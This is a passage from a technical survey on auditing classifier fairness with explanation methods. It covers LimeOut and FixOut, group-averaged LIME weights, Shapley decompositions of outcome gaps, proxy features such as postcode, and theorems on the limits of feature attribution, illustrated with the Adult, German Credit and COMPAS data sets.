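The averaging is meant to protect accuracy, which tends to fall when all the flagged features are removed at once. On the Adult census data, the flagged features were race, sex and marital status. On German Credit, a data set of 1,000 loan applicants labelled as good or bad risks, they were sex, being a foreign worker and having a registered telephone.

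| Data and classifier | Accuracy, original | Accuracy without all flagged features | Accuracy, averaged ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 82.65% | 81.97% | 84.18% |
| Adult, random forest | 83.49% | 81.6% | 83.86% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 74.67% | 69% | 74.67% |

For logistic regression on Adult, the pooled weight of sex fell from 1.80 to 0.48, and race and marital status dropped out of the top ten. On German Credit, the weight of being a foreign worker fell from 5.40 to 2.59, and the other two flagged features also dropped out of the top ten.

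However, the ensemble still uses the flagged features. When three features are flagged, LimeOut trains four classifiers, and two of them still use sex. With i flagged features, each remains in i − 1 of the i + 1 classifiers, which is a third of them when i = 2, half when i = 3 and 9 out of 11 when i = 10. So LimeOut reduces the use of each sensitive feature less when a model relies on many of them.

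Some of the reliance on a sensitive feature can also move to a related feature. In the random forest on Adult, the weight of sex fell from 1.24 to 0.31, but the weight of "relationship", a feature whose values include "husband", rose from 0.22 to 0.41. Bhargava and colleagues say that LimeOut also removes features highly correlated with the sensitive ones, yet "relationship" was still in the ensemble's top ten.

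LimeOut did not change the random forest on German Credit because only one listed feature was in the model's top ten. With one feature, removing each separately and removing all of them produce the same classifier, so there is nothing to average. The model's accuracy was only 59%, and Bhargava and colleagues found that dropping the feature would have improved it. They suggest using the retrained model in such cases.

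### Does less reliance make outcomes fairer?

The first LimeOut experiments did not measure outcomes, so Alves, Bhargava and colleagues (2020) did so in a follow-up, *Making ML models fairer through explanations*. They ran LimeOut on five data sets with four kinds of classifier, repeating each experiment ten times. Accuracy hardly changed. On German Credit, demographic parity and other outcome measures generally improved, though not for foreign workers. On Adult, most measures hardly changed and one got worse. On records of American law students, most measures again hardly changed, though one classifier showed some improvement by race. Alves and colleagues summarise these results as consistent improvement on most measures, but for Adult and the law students it is more accurate to say that most measures got no worse.

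The follow-up also shows that lengthening the list can change a model's result from fair to unfair, even though the model behaves the same. The law-school data have only 11 features, so a top ten includes nearly all of them, and sex made the list with a pooled weight of −0.07, when the largest was −12.6. American mortgage data have 28 features, and every model trained on them passed the top-ten test. When Alves and colleagues extended the list to 15, some of these models failed. Most of the models that failed on the mortgage data and on a set of Taiwanese credit-card records had fairly equal outcomes to begin with.

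Alves and colleagues also adapted the procedure to other types of data and other explanation methods, and the extended version became known as FixOut. Whichever explainer they use, they still infer from a feature's high rank that the model is unfair.

### The weight of sex in three data sets

Papanikou and colleagues directly compared group profiles with measured gaps. They trained random forests to predict income on the Adult data and on 2023 census data from California and Louisiana. For the positive-rate gap, they explained favourable predictions for 100 people from each group (50 in Louisiana) and averaged the weights by group. They used LIME and SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among the features using Shapley values.

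| | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-rate gap, men minus women | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.256 |
| Difference in mean weight of sex, LIME | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| Difference in mean weight of sex, SHAP | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| Gap after retraining without sex | 0.152 | 0.064 | 0.129 |

In all three data sets, sex counted for men and against women in LIME's explanations. The LIME differences and the gaps are both largest in Louisiana, then Adult, then California. The SHAP differences are in another order, with Adult far below the other two. This order matches how much the gap fell when the researchers retrained without sex as a feature. It fell by 0.013 on Adult, 0.044 in California and 0.127 in Louisiana. These patterns are consistent with LIME tracking the size of a gap and SHAP tracking how much of it depends on the protected attribute, but they don't establish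 it.

Three data sets are too few to support that claim, because two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six by chance. The data sets also aren't independent, since two come from the same survey in the same year and all three are used to predict income with the same kind of model.

The results for race also count against the pattern. In California the gap by race was larger than the gap by sex (0.137 against 0.108), but LIME's difference for race was much smaller (0.030 against 0.116). The same was true in Louisiana, where the gaps were 0.261 for race and 0.256 for sex, and the LIME differences were 0.095 and 0.216. On Adult the gap between white and Black people was 0.099, but the LIME difference was only 0.002. LIME's result may well have been correct for that model, because retraining it without race left the gap at 0.102. If so, the weight measures the model's use of race,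 and anyone who read it as a measure of the gap would have missed a gap of about ten percentage points. SHAP gave −0.092 for the same model, a sizeable difference in the opposite direction.

LIME's figures also barely changed with the fairness measure. Papanikou and colleagues explained only correct approvals to examine equal opportunity, and added mistaken approvals to examine equalized odds. On the Adult dataset, the LIME difference was 0.132 for all approvals, 0.131 for correct ones and 0.132 for mistaken ones, although the three outcome gaps ranged from 8.4 to 16.5 percentage points.

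The evidence for using the sign of the weight is stronger. Papanikou and colleagues also used COMPAS, the dataset on criminal defendants, where the model treated men less favourably than women. The weight of sex was negative for men, and the weights of race counted against African-American defendants, who were the disadvantaged group by every outcome measure.

### Signed and absolute averages

An analyst can average the signed weights or their absolute values, and the two methods often give different results. When Papanikou and colleagues averaged absolute weights on the Adult dataset, sex was almost equally important for men and women. The signed averages showed that sex mostly counted against women.

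This is because a component in LIME means "keeps this person's value", so the weight of sex compares samples of the person's own sex with samples of the other. Suppose a model gives every man a probability 0.1 higher than it would give an otherwise identical woman. The weight of sex is then +0.1 for a man and −0.1 for a woman. The signed averages for the two groups differ by 0.2, while the absolute averages are both 0.1 and have a difference of zero. The signed difference is twice the effect of sex on the probability, so the LIME row in the table above is not on the same scale as the row of gaps.

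Absolute averages show only whether a feature matters equally strongly in both groups, which signed averages can hide. If half the women in a data set have high incomes, each with a weight of +0.4, and half have low incomes, each with a weight of −0.4, the signed average for income is zero even though income matters a great deal to each woman's prediction. Reporting both averages, or the full spread of weights, avoids this problem.

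Pooling signed weights from men and women together is worse. LimeOut's pooled weights are signed and are presumably totals over the selected cases, since they are too large to be average effects on a probability (capital gain has a weight of −23.8 on Adult). The total for sex would then depend on how many of those cases are men. In one experiment on Adult by Alves and colleagues, the weight of sex went from 0.69 in the original model to −0.24 in the ensemble. This might mean that the ensemble favours women, or only that submodular pick chose more women the second time.

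The choice of people to explain can matter as much as the signs of the weights. The example lender has cut-offs of 5 for group A and 6 for group B. If each applicant is explained using a window of half a point on either side of her score, the weight of her own group is the share of that window between 5 and 6, positive for A and negative for B.

| Applicants explained | Mean signed weight of group, A | Mean signed weight of group, B |
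|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Approved applicants only | +0.18 | −0.03 |

The average over everyone has size 0.10, equal to the average difference in treatment. Any window of up to two points on either side gives the same answer, so averaging has removed the dependence on kernel width that makes individual explanations easy to dispute. The cancellation is exact only because the scores are evenly spread, but it is still an advantage of averaging.

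When the average includes only approved applicants, the weight in B almost disappears. The people harmed by the higher cut-off all scored between 5 and 6. The lender refused all of them, so an average over approvals leaves them out. This matters less with a wide kernel, which gives everyone nearly the same weight, and that may be why the LIME figures of Papanikou and colleagues hardly varied between kinds of approval.

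### No weight on group, and a gap of 50 points

Suppose a model approves everyone in postcode P and refuses everyone in Q, the only other postcode. Postcode P contains 80% of group A and 30% of group B, so the positive-rate gap is 50 percentage points. The model does not use group. LIME correctly gives this protected attribute a weight of zero for every applicant, so an auditor who looked only at that weight would miss the gap.

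The gap does show up under postcode, provided that the auditor keeps the signs and explains everyone. Keeping one's postcode is worth +1 to a resident of P and −1 to a resident of Q:

- group A: 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6
- group B: 0.3 × (+1) + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

The difference of 1.0 is twice the gap, as before. With absolute weights, both groups average 1 and the difference disappears. If the auditor explains only approved applicants, the two profiles are identical with either kind of average, because these applicants all live in P and all have a weight of +1.

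LimeOut would flag this model only if the user had put postcode on the list, and even then it would do nothing, because postcode would be the only flagged feature. Deciding which features are proxies requires knowledge that the weights don't contain. When Papanikou and colleagues retrained their Adult classifier without sex, the weights of marital status and relationship rose. Someone who knows how these features relate to sex can infer that they probably took over some of its role, but the weights would look the same if these features were simply useful for prediction.

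Conversely, group can get a nonzero weight when the gap in approval rates is zero. Suppose scores run evenly from 0 to 10 in group A but only from 0 to 8 in group B, because the scoring system underrates B. A single cut-off of 5 would approve 50% of A and 37.5% of B, so the lender uses a cut-off of 4 for B to approve 50% of each group. The decision now depends on group: at a score of 4.5, a member of B gets the loan and a member of A does not. Group therefore gets a nonzero weight, and removing it from the model would bring back the gap of 12.5 percentage points. Whether such a rule is fair is a moral and legal question that can't be answered from the weight of group.

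A feature with a small weight can still matter to an individual's prediction. *Making Fair ML Software using Trustworthy Explanation* (Chakraborty, Peng and Menzies, 2020) describes a 42-year-old Black woman in the Adult data for whom a logistic regression predicted a low income. Changing her sex and race to male and white reversed the prediction, yet LIME's explanation ranked sex eighth and did not include race. It ranked capital gain first, although hers was zero, as it was for all five similar people the researchers compared her with.

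Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to LIME's unrealistic samples. That may be part of the reason, but a ranking of weights could miss this case even with ideal samples. If a person's predicted probability is just under the cut-off, a small increase is enough to change the decision, and sex and race together may produce that increase even when other features have larger weights. LIME ranks features by how strongly they move the probability, so the researchers had to change her sex and race and query the model again to find out whether those two features decided the outcome.

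### Searching for groups with different profiles

So far the analyst has chosen the groups. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for the subgroup whose profile differs most from everyone else's. Their measure, feature importance disparity, has a simple form when averaged:

disparity(j, g) = | average importance of feature j in subgroup g − average importance of j over everyone |.

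In the postcode example, if A and B are the same size, the signed average for postcode over everyone is +0.1. The disparity for postcode is 0.5 for each group, and the disparity for the feature "group" is zero.

An example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork motivates the measure. Bright students in the majority study finance, while those in a small minority study mathematics. A classifier that looks for finance students will find most of the bright students but miss those in the minority. Each subject's importance as a predictor differs between the groups, and that difference suggests where the classifier goes wrong.

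Testing each sex and each race separately is easy, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes, and finding the worst one is NP-hard. Chang and colleagues turn the search into a series of ordinary classification problems, for which good approximate methods exist. Their subgroups can also have partial members, so a person with parents of two races might count as half a member of each racial group. They tested the search on four data sets with LIME, SHAP and two other measures of importance. In about half of the tests, combinations of attributes gave larger disparities on new data than any single attribute did. Checking on new data is essential because a search through so many subgroups will find some large difference by chance.

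On COMPAS, using SHAP, the search found a subgroup of about 9% of the training data, largely Native American and African-American men, for whom the number of prior offences mattered much more than usual. Accuracy for this subgroup was only about 1% lower than for everyone, and the false positive rate only about 1% higher. Chang and colleagues warn that a disparity in feature importance does not guarantee a disparity in fairness, although they often found the two together.

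Training a separate model for the subgroup cut its false positive rate by 7.5% and raised its accuracy by 7%. Dropping prior offences from the original model reduced the disparity moderately but made the predictions noticeably worse. The separate model was the better remedy, but using it means choosing a person's model by race and sex, which a test like LimeOut's is meant to detect. Chang and colleagues also suggest asking whether police treat these men differently. If they do, the record of prior offences would itself be a biased measurement, and reweighting features would not correct that bias.

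### Similar explanations as a training goal

A developer can penalise differences between explanations during training instead of comparing them afterwards. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) does this with integrated gradients, which measure each feature's contribution relative to a reference case. The method computes two explanations for the same person, one relative to the average member of group A with the same true label and the other relative to the average member of group B with that label. It scales both explanations to the same overall size and penalises the distance between them. A second penalty reduces the equalized-odds gap.

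| Data set | Difference in explanations, ordinary training | Difference in explanations, both penalties | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary training | Equalized-odds gap, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 | 0.066 | 0.333 | 0.120 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Adult | 0.191 | 0.054 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.076 | 0.062 |

The explanations became much more alike on every data set, but the outcomes became clearly fairer only on German Credit. Across 140 trained models, the correlation between the equalized-odds gap and the difference in explanations was 0.244, so the gap accounted for about 6% of the variation in that difference. On Adult, the two were uncorrelated.

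The COMPAS row needs caution. The model's F1 score (the harmonic mean of the share of positive predictions that are right and the share of actual positives it finds) was 0.967. Papanikou and colleagues' classifier was only 68% accurate on COMPAS, so the high F1 score may mean that a feature revealed the outcome. In a separate COMPAS experiment, a model trained without either penalty had an explanation difference of 0.030, lower than the 0.034 in the table.

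A more basic problem with the measure is that the postcode model can pass it perfectly despite a gap of 50 points. Suppose the model's score depends only on whether a person lives in P. Postcode then contributes positively for a resident of P and negatively for a resident of Q, whichever group's average member they are compared with. Once each person's two explanations are scaled to the same size, they are identical, so the difference is zero for everyone.

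In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) themselves object to comparing explanations that have different references. In their example, one applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and another earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. If the model gives income the same weight for both and each group's average is the reference, income contributes 10 units to the first explanation and 7 to the second, so the higher-earning applicant appears to get less credit for income. With $50,000 as the reference for both, the contributions are 10 and 12. The objection seems to apply at least as strongly when the two explanations concern the same person, because then only the reference differs.

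Their alternative, counterfactual explanation consistency (CEC), matches each person with the most similar real person in the other group who has the same true label and similar values on financial features that the analyst considers legitimate. CEC explains both people's decisions relative to a common reference and scores the difference between the explanations from 0 (same proportions) to 1 (exactly opposite). It targets cases where two similar people get the same decision for different reasons. On German Credit, this applied to 90% to 92% of people under three standard methods for making outcomes fair, 68% under ordinary training, and 17% when CEC was part of the training goal.

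CEC does detect the postcode model. If finances are unrelated to postcode, 62% of matched pairs live in different postcodes. Each of those pairs scores 1, so the average is 0.62. But if half of each group lived in P, the gap would be zero and the average would still be 0.5, because half the pairs would differ in postcode. A high score can therefore come from ordinary differences between the matched people, as Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge. Closer matching reduces this problem only for the features used in the match.

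They also suggest that consistent explanations may lead to fair outcomes. When they trained a model on German Credit with the CEC penalty and no penalty on outcomes, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.26 to exactly zero, with an F1 score of 0.8235. But the penalty probably produced a model that approves everyone. Such a model would also have a gap of zero and, because 70% of the applicants in that data set are good risks, an F1 score of 2 × 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.8235.

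The results on Adult are harder to dismiss. Training with penalties on both CEC and outcomes cut the CEC score from 0.478 to 0.083 and the equalized-odds gap from 0.124 to 0.062, while the F1 score fell only from 0.678 to 0.656. A model that gave everyone the same prediction could not have achieved that F1 score, because most people in the data earn less than $50,000. The outcome penalty may account for some or all of the reduction in the equalized-odds gap, since the experiment that separated the two penalties used only German Credit.

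## Dividing a measured gap among the features

An auditor who averages LIME's local weights by group learns which features count for one group and against another, but the differences between the groups' averages do not add up to the gap. In the postcode example they came to 1.0 when the gap was 0.5. SHAP's values add up exactly to each prediction, so their averages add up to the average prediction in each group, and the differences between those averages add up to the gap. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that SHAP values can be computed with LIME's regression by changing the proximity kernel and dropping the penalty.

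### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the team members are the features and the earnings are the model's output. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are known, and let M be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ].

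The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φ_i is the average change from adding feature i, over all orderings.

Suppose a lender approves an application only if income is high and the record is clean, and an unknown feature counts as low income or a past default. For an approved applicant, revealing income first changes nothing, and revealing the clean record then turns refusal into approval. In the reverse order, income makes the whole difference. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5, and the two values add up to the classifier's output of 1 for approval. If the lender instead required only a high income or a clean record, each feature would still get 0.5, so the two rules cannot be distinguished from this applicant's Shapley values alone.

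Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. Local accuracy requires the numbers to sum to f(x). Missingness requires an absent feature to get zero. Consistency requires that a feature's number not fall if the model changes so that the feature makes at least as much difference as before in every combination of the other features.

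### KernelSHAP

LIME's explanation is also a sum of one number per component, so the Shapley values are the only solution of its regression that could satisfy all three conditions. *GLIME* (2023) notes that LIME's usual settings often violate local accuracy or consistency. KernelSHAP, the version of the regression that does recover Shapley values, keeps the squared loss, sets Ω to zero and uses the kernel

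π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ],

where k is the number of components switched on and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M. This forces g to match f exactly on x itself and on the case with everything switched off.

For the AND lender, the two infinite kernel weights fix the constant at 0 and make the two local weights add up to 1. The remaining combinations have equal kernel weights, so least squares sets each local weight to 0.5. With LIME's kernel, each local weight was 0.8 and the constant was −0.67.

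The new kernel no longer measures closeness to x. With four components, a sample that keeps one has a weight of 0.25, the same as a sample that keeps three, while one that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that this kernel and LIME's exponential one divide non-linear effects among the features quite differently. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* points out that KernelSHAP also drops LIME's brackets for tabular data. Because Ω is zero, the explanation has no length limit, so a text of 100 different words gets 100 contributions.

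In practice SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from a reference population and averages f over them. For a linear model with independent features, the contribution of feature j then has a simple form:

φ_j(x) = w_j · (x_j − average of x_j in the reference population).

### The gap as a sum

Local accuracy means that every applicant's output is

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁(x) + … + φ_M(x),

where φ₀ is the average output over the reference population and is the same for everyone. Averaging over group A, then over group B, and subtracting removes φ₀:

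average f in A − average f in B = Σ over j of [ average φ_j in A − average φ_j in B ].

Each term on the right is one feature's share of the gap. *FairCanary* (2021) points out that an auditor who has everyone's Shapley values can reuse them to explain the gap between any two groups.

Suppose a lender's score is 0.1, plus 0.3 for a high income, plus 0.2 for living in a certain postcode.

| Feature | Weight | Group A with the feature | Group B with the feature | Share of the gap |
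|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.3 | 60% | 40% | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| Postcode | 0.2 | 70% | 20% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |

The average score is 0.42 in group A and 0.26 in group B, and the shares for income and postcode add up to the full gap of 0.16. Income has the larger weight, but postcode has the larger share because the groups differ more in where they live than in income.

This is a gap in average scores. It equals the positive-rate gap only if f returns the decision, or if the lender approves each applicant at random with a probability equal to the score. The example lender has cut-offs of 5 and 6, but its scores have the same distribution in both groups, so explaining the scores gives a gap of zero and leaves nothing to divide. Explaining the decisions, with the actual applicants as the reference population, assigns 10 points to group and none to score, as stated earlier.

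### What LIME leaves over

Plain LIME does not force g to match f on x, so the corresponding equation has two extra terms. Every component is switched on for x itself, which gives

f(x) = w₀(x) + w₁(x) + … + w_M(x) + r(x),

where w₀ is the intercept (the constant in the local surrogate) and r is the residual, the amount by which g misses f. Unlike φ₀, the intercept differs from one applicant to the next. The gap between groups therefore includes a difference in average intercepts and a difference in average residuals, and neither belongs to any feature.

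For the lender with the two weights, a linear surrogate is exact and the residuals are zero. The intercept still causes trouble:

| Term | Average in A | Average in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.28 | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| Income | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Postcode | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The local weights add up to 0.32, twice the gap, and the intercept offsets half of that total. The sum is doubled for the same reason as the weight of sex was. LIME compares each person with someone who has the opposite value (so income counts as +0.3 or −0.3), whereas SHAP compares each person with the average. The intercept is the score of an applicant who is the opposite in every respect, and this score is higher for applicants in B than for those in A.

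Halving LIME's figures would correct this example, but the right correction depends on the number of values a feature can take. If income had four equally common levels instead of two, LIME would compare each level with the average of the other three, which would inflate income's figure by a third instead of doubling it. Income's 0.06 would become 0.08, while postcode's 0.10 would still become 0.20. Income would then seem to account for 29% of the total instead of its true share of 37.5%.

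Residuals appear as soon as f is not additive. Take the AND lender again, with two groups of equal size. Half of A has a high income and a clean record, and the other half has neither. In B, half have only the high income and half have only the clean record. The lender approves 50% of A and nobody in B. Using the proximity weights from the earlier example, the differences between the groups are:

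| Term | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Clean record | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Intercept | −0.83 | 0 |
| Residual | 0.13 | 0 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An auditor who looked only at LIME's bar charts would see contributions totaling 1.2 for a gap of 0.5. SHAP's shares do add up to the gap, but SHAP has no separate share for combinations of features. High incomes are equally common in the two groups, and so are clean records. The groups differ only in how often the same person has both.

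### Explaining the disparity directly

*Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) uses Shapley values to split a different quantity among the features. It replaces f(x) with f(x) divided by the group's share of the population, with a plus sign for one group and a minus sign for the other. The average of this quantity over everybody is the gap. If no features are known, both groups have the same average output, so the gap is zero and there is no constant term left over.

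For any one person, the change only multiplies f by a fixed number. Shapley values scale by the same number, so the resulting shares equal the differences in average SHAP contributions above, provided that both calculations explain the same output and treat unknown features alike. The new formulation is useful because it extends easily to other definitions of fairness. For equal opportunity, the calculation includes only people whose true label is favourable. For conditional demographic parity, which permits differences due to certain accepted features, it compares people who match on those features.

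Begley and colleagues tested whether a developer could hide unfairness from such an explanation. They trained a neural network on the Adult census data, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when a person's sex was switched. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on more than 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Sex's share of the gap correctly fell to zero, because the output no longer depended on it. But the gap only fell from 0.193 to 0.184, and the shares of marital status and relationship rose. The shares have to add up to the gap, so their total still showed the unfairness.

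The protection covers only the total gap. A developer can still choose how to divide it among the features, and a share attributed to marital status looks more innocent than one attributed to sex.

### Simulated reporting errors

With real data, nobody knows the correct division of a gap, so Lundberg simulated a lender in *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a 2020 tutorial for the SHAP software. The simulation had 10,000 people, about half of them women, and the true risk of default did not depend on sex. A model predicted the risk from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Lundberg then introduced errors one at a time.

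Subtracting a random amount of up to 30,000 from women's reported incomes made their predicted risk higher than men's, and the decomposition correctly attributed the gap to reported income. Under-reporting women's late payments made their predicted risk lower, and the decomposition correctly attributed this to late payments.

Errors in the labels were harder to trace. When the simulation under-reported women's defaults, no gap appeared, because none of the four features was related to sex and the model could not learn the error. With a fifth feature that was related to sex, a score for purchases of "brand X", a gap appeared and the decomposition assigned it to brand X, even though that feature was measured correctly. Adding sex to the model moved all of brand X's share to sex, while a share due to an error in job history stayed where it was. This suggests a way for a developer who can retrain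 the model to tell label errors from feature errors, though it requires deliberately training a model that uses sex.

The simulation was a favourable test because the model consisted of decision trees with one split each. Its output, measured in log-odds, was therefore a sum of functions of single features, with no joint effects to divide among them. The method also could not distinguish an error in reported income from a real difference. As the SHAP tutorial acknowledges, reported income would have been responsible for the gap in the same way if women in the simulation had truly earned less. The remedy would be different, since an error can be corrected at its source.

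### Credit for combinations

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, give separate credit to combinations of features. If a group's approval rate is p, the variance of its yes-or-no decisions is p(1 − p), and dividing by 1 − p gives p. The gap between two groups' approval rates is therefore the difference between their scaled variances. They divide each group's variance among single features and combinations of features, using a long-established statistical method. A feature's fairness influence function is its share of the scaled variance in the most favoured group minus its share in the least favoured group.

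Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that grants health insurance based on fitness and income. It approves 69.5% of young people and 16.5% of elderly people, a gap of 0.53. The estimated influences are 0.355 for fitness, 0.098 for income and 0.055 for the two together. They add up to about 0.51, and the remaining 0.02 is estimation error. When Ghosh and colleagues lowered the income threshold for less fit people, who are mostly elderly, the gap almost vanished. The influence of income fell to −0.388, while the influence of fitness was 0.322 and that of the two together was 0.07.

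They criticise the SHAP-based methods for building a population-level property out of explanations of individuals, and report that their own influences approximated the gap better in experiments. The criticism seems mistaken, since averages of exact Shapley values for the decisions add up to the gap. Any shortfall must come from estimating the values or from explaining something other than the decisions.

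The variance approach also has a serious weakness when the model uses the protected attribute. Everyone within a group has the same value of that attribute, so it explains none of the variance and its influence is always zero. For the example lender, all the variance within each group comes from the score. The influence of the score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the method attributes the whole gap to a feature that has the same distribution in both groups. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if a classifier approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, every influence is zero, although the gap is as large as possible.

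An entry for combinations doesn't guarantee a helpful answer either. In the example where A has both features or neither and B has exactly one, the definition assigns 0.5 to income, 0.5 to the clean record and −0.5 to the combination.

### Shares that cancel

Features' shares can have opposite signs, so large differences may cancel and leave a small gap. Suppose the lender with the two weights also adds 0.2 for first-time applicants, who make up 10% of A and 90% of B. The new feature's share is −0.16, which cancels the 0.06 and 0.10. The groups now have equal average scores, but the scores of repeat applicants in B have not changed.

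In one case in Lundberg's simulation, under-reporting women's job history raised their predicted risk and under-reporting their defaults lowered it, leaving an overall gap too small to detect. The decomposition showed both effects. Women who did not shop at brand X were still worse off than they should have been. In a model that Begley and colleagues had trained to be fair, sex and relationship almost perfectly offset the effects of marital status and other features.

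Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, added significance tests to this kind of decomposition. They first divide a measure of performance between the groups, then divide each group's part among the features. On census data, they examined the true positive rate, the share of people earning over $50,000 whom the classifier recognised. They express it relative to a random classifier's rate of 0.5, so their gap of 0.482 in favour of men corresponds to 24 percentage points. They also compared Shapley values with other rules for dividing a total, including these two:

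| Rule | Age | Education | Hours worked | Marital status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.430 | 0.067 | 0.281 | −0.296 | 0.48 |
| Equal Surplus | 0.817 | −0.152 | 0.218 | −0.402 | 0.48 |
| Solidarity | 0.131 | 0.042 | 0.087 | −0.019 | 0.24 |

The Solidarity total is smaller because that rule also moves the two groups' values closer together. Age accounts for 89% of the total under the first rule, 170% under the second and 54% under the third. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use a vote among five rules to decide whether each feature contributes significantly. The vote can identify features worth investigating, but not the size of their shares.

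Marital status reduces the gap here, but it was a major source of unfairness in Begley and colleagues' network. The two results need not conflict, because one covers only high earners while the other covers everybody, and the models used different features.

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, proposed a measure of cancellation:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of the shares| / (sum of the shares' absolute sizes).

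The ratio is 0 when all the shares have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. For the Shapley row above, it is 1 − 0.482/1.074 = 0.55. A high ratio does not by itself indicate unfairness, and Özbulak and colleagues use it only as a diagnostic.

They trained 960 models to classify images of skin lesions and to detect glaucoma, and extended three existing methods for equalizing error rates with a penalty on differences in contributions. At comparable accuracy, the best models with the penalty had equalized-odds gaps 9% to 39% smaller than the best models without it. The cancellation ratio fell from 0.63–0.83 to 0.29–0.46.

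Part of the improvement in the gaps may come from a wider search. The researchers tried 25 combinations of settings for each method with the added penalty and five for each method without it, and they picked the best models using the test data. The "features" are numbers inside the network that a doctor could not interpret. The shares add up exactly only because the network's last layer is linear.

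### Reference populations and correlated features

SHAP's contributions depend on the reference population. For a linear model, the choice of reference doesn't affect how the gap is divided, because the reference average is the same for both groups and cancels when one group's contributions are subtracted from the other's. For other models, it can change the shares. If the reference for the example lender is a single member of B with a score of 0, the group feature's share of the gap falls from 10 points to 5 and the score's share rises from 0 to 5, leaving the total unchanged.

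A comparison always needs a standard, and the analyst should choose one that suits the question and report it. For a gap between applicants, the natural standard is the applicants. In the lender example, using any mixture of A and B as the standard gives the same answer of 10 and 0.

Correlated features make it harder to decide how to fill in the features that are unknown. The marginal version draws them from the reference population regardless of what is known. The conditional version draws them only from people who match on the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. The model discussed earlier approves everyone in postcode P, home to 80% of A and 30% of B. If the groups are the same size, the marginal version gives postcode all 50 points of the gap, while the conditional version gives 25 to postcode and 25 to group. The conditional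 version gives points to group, although the model has no group input, because knowing someone's group helps to predict where she lives.

The marginal version better shows what the model uses, but it queries f on unrealistic applicants, as LIME does. The conditional version avoids such applicants and shows which information predicts the decision. Begley and colleagues call the conditional version the more natural choice, but use the marginal version in their main presentation because it is more common.

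Correlation also makes the shares unstable when a developer retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use the features differently. For example, Begley and colleagues' two networks made nearly identical decisions, but sex had a share in one and none in the other. An auditor can reduce the instability by reporting the sum of the shares of closely related features, such as marital status and relationship.

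### What a share does not predict

The shares describe the current f applied to the current applicants, so they may not predict how much the gap would shrink if a feature changed. For the lender with two weights, the gap would fall by exactly 0.10 if the groups had the same proportion living in the postcode and nothing else changed. But people who move may also change jobs, and a lender that deletes postcode and retrains will get different weights on the other features. The shares also do not show why the groups' incomes or addresses differ.

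Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even the model's own behaviour is hard to infer from contributions that add up. Their result covers any method that is complete and linear, as SHAP is. Complete means that the contributions sum to f(x) minus the reference average. Linear means that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. Suppose someone uses a feature's contribution to decide between two descriptions of how f responds to that feature near x, for example that it rises or that it falls. In the worst case, the rate of correct answers when the first description is true and the rate when the second is true add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

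Suppose income is the model's only feature. If an applicant's predicted chance of repaying is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, completeness fixes income's contribution at +0.1, whether a higher income would raise her predicted chance or lower it. The proof extends this to many features by changing f far from x, which affects the reference average but not how f behaves near x.

The theorem applies to neural networks and other model classes rich enough to include such functions, but not to linear models. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer. But the problem also arises outside contrived cases. For a simple family of polynomials, the sign of the contribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. In experiments with neural networks on real data, SHAP was close to guessing on whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature.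 LIME and gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Completeness, which makes SHAP's contributions add up to the gap, is one of the properties behind the failure.

The decomposition is still correct arithmetic, but the theorem undermines the inference from "income accounts for half the gap" to "raising incomes in group B would halve the gap". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing such claims directly, by changing the feature and querying the model again. In the example where A has both features or neither and B has exactly one, SHAP attributes 25 of the 50 points to income. If the auditor resubmits every application from B with a high income, the lender approves the half with clean records, which closes the whole gap.

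## Whether a surrogate keeps the fairness of the model it copies

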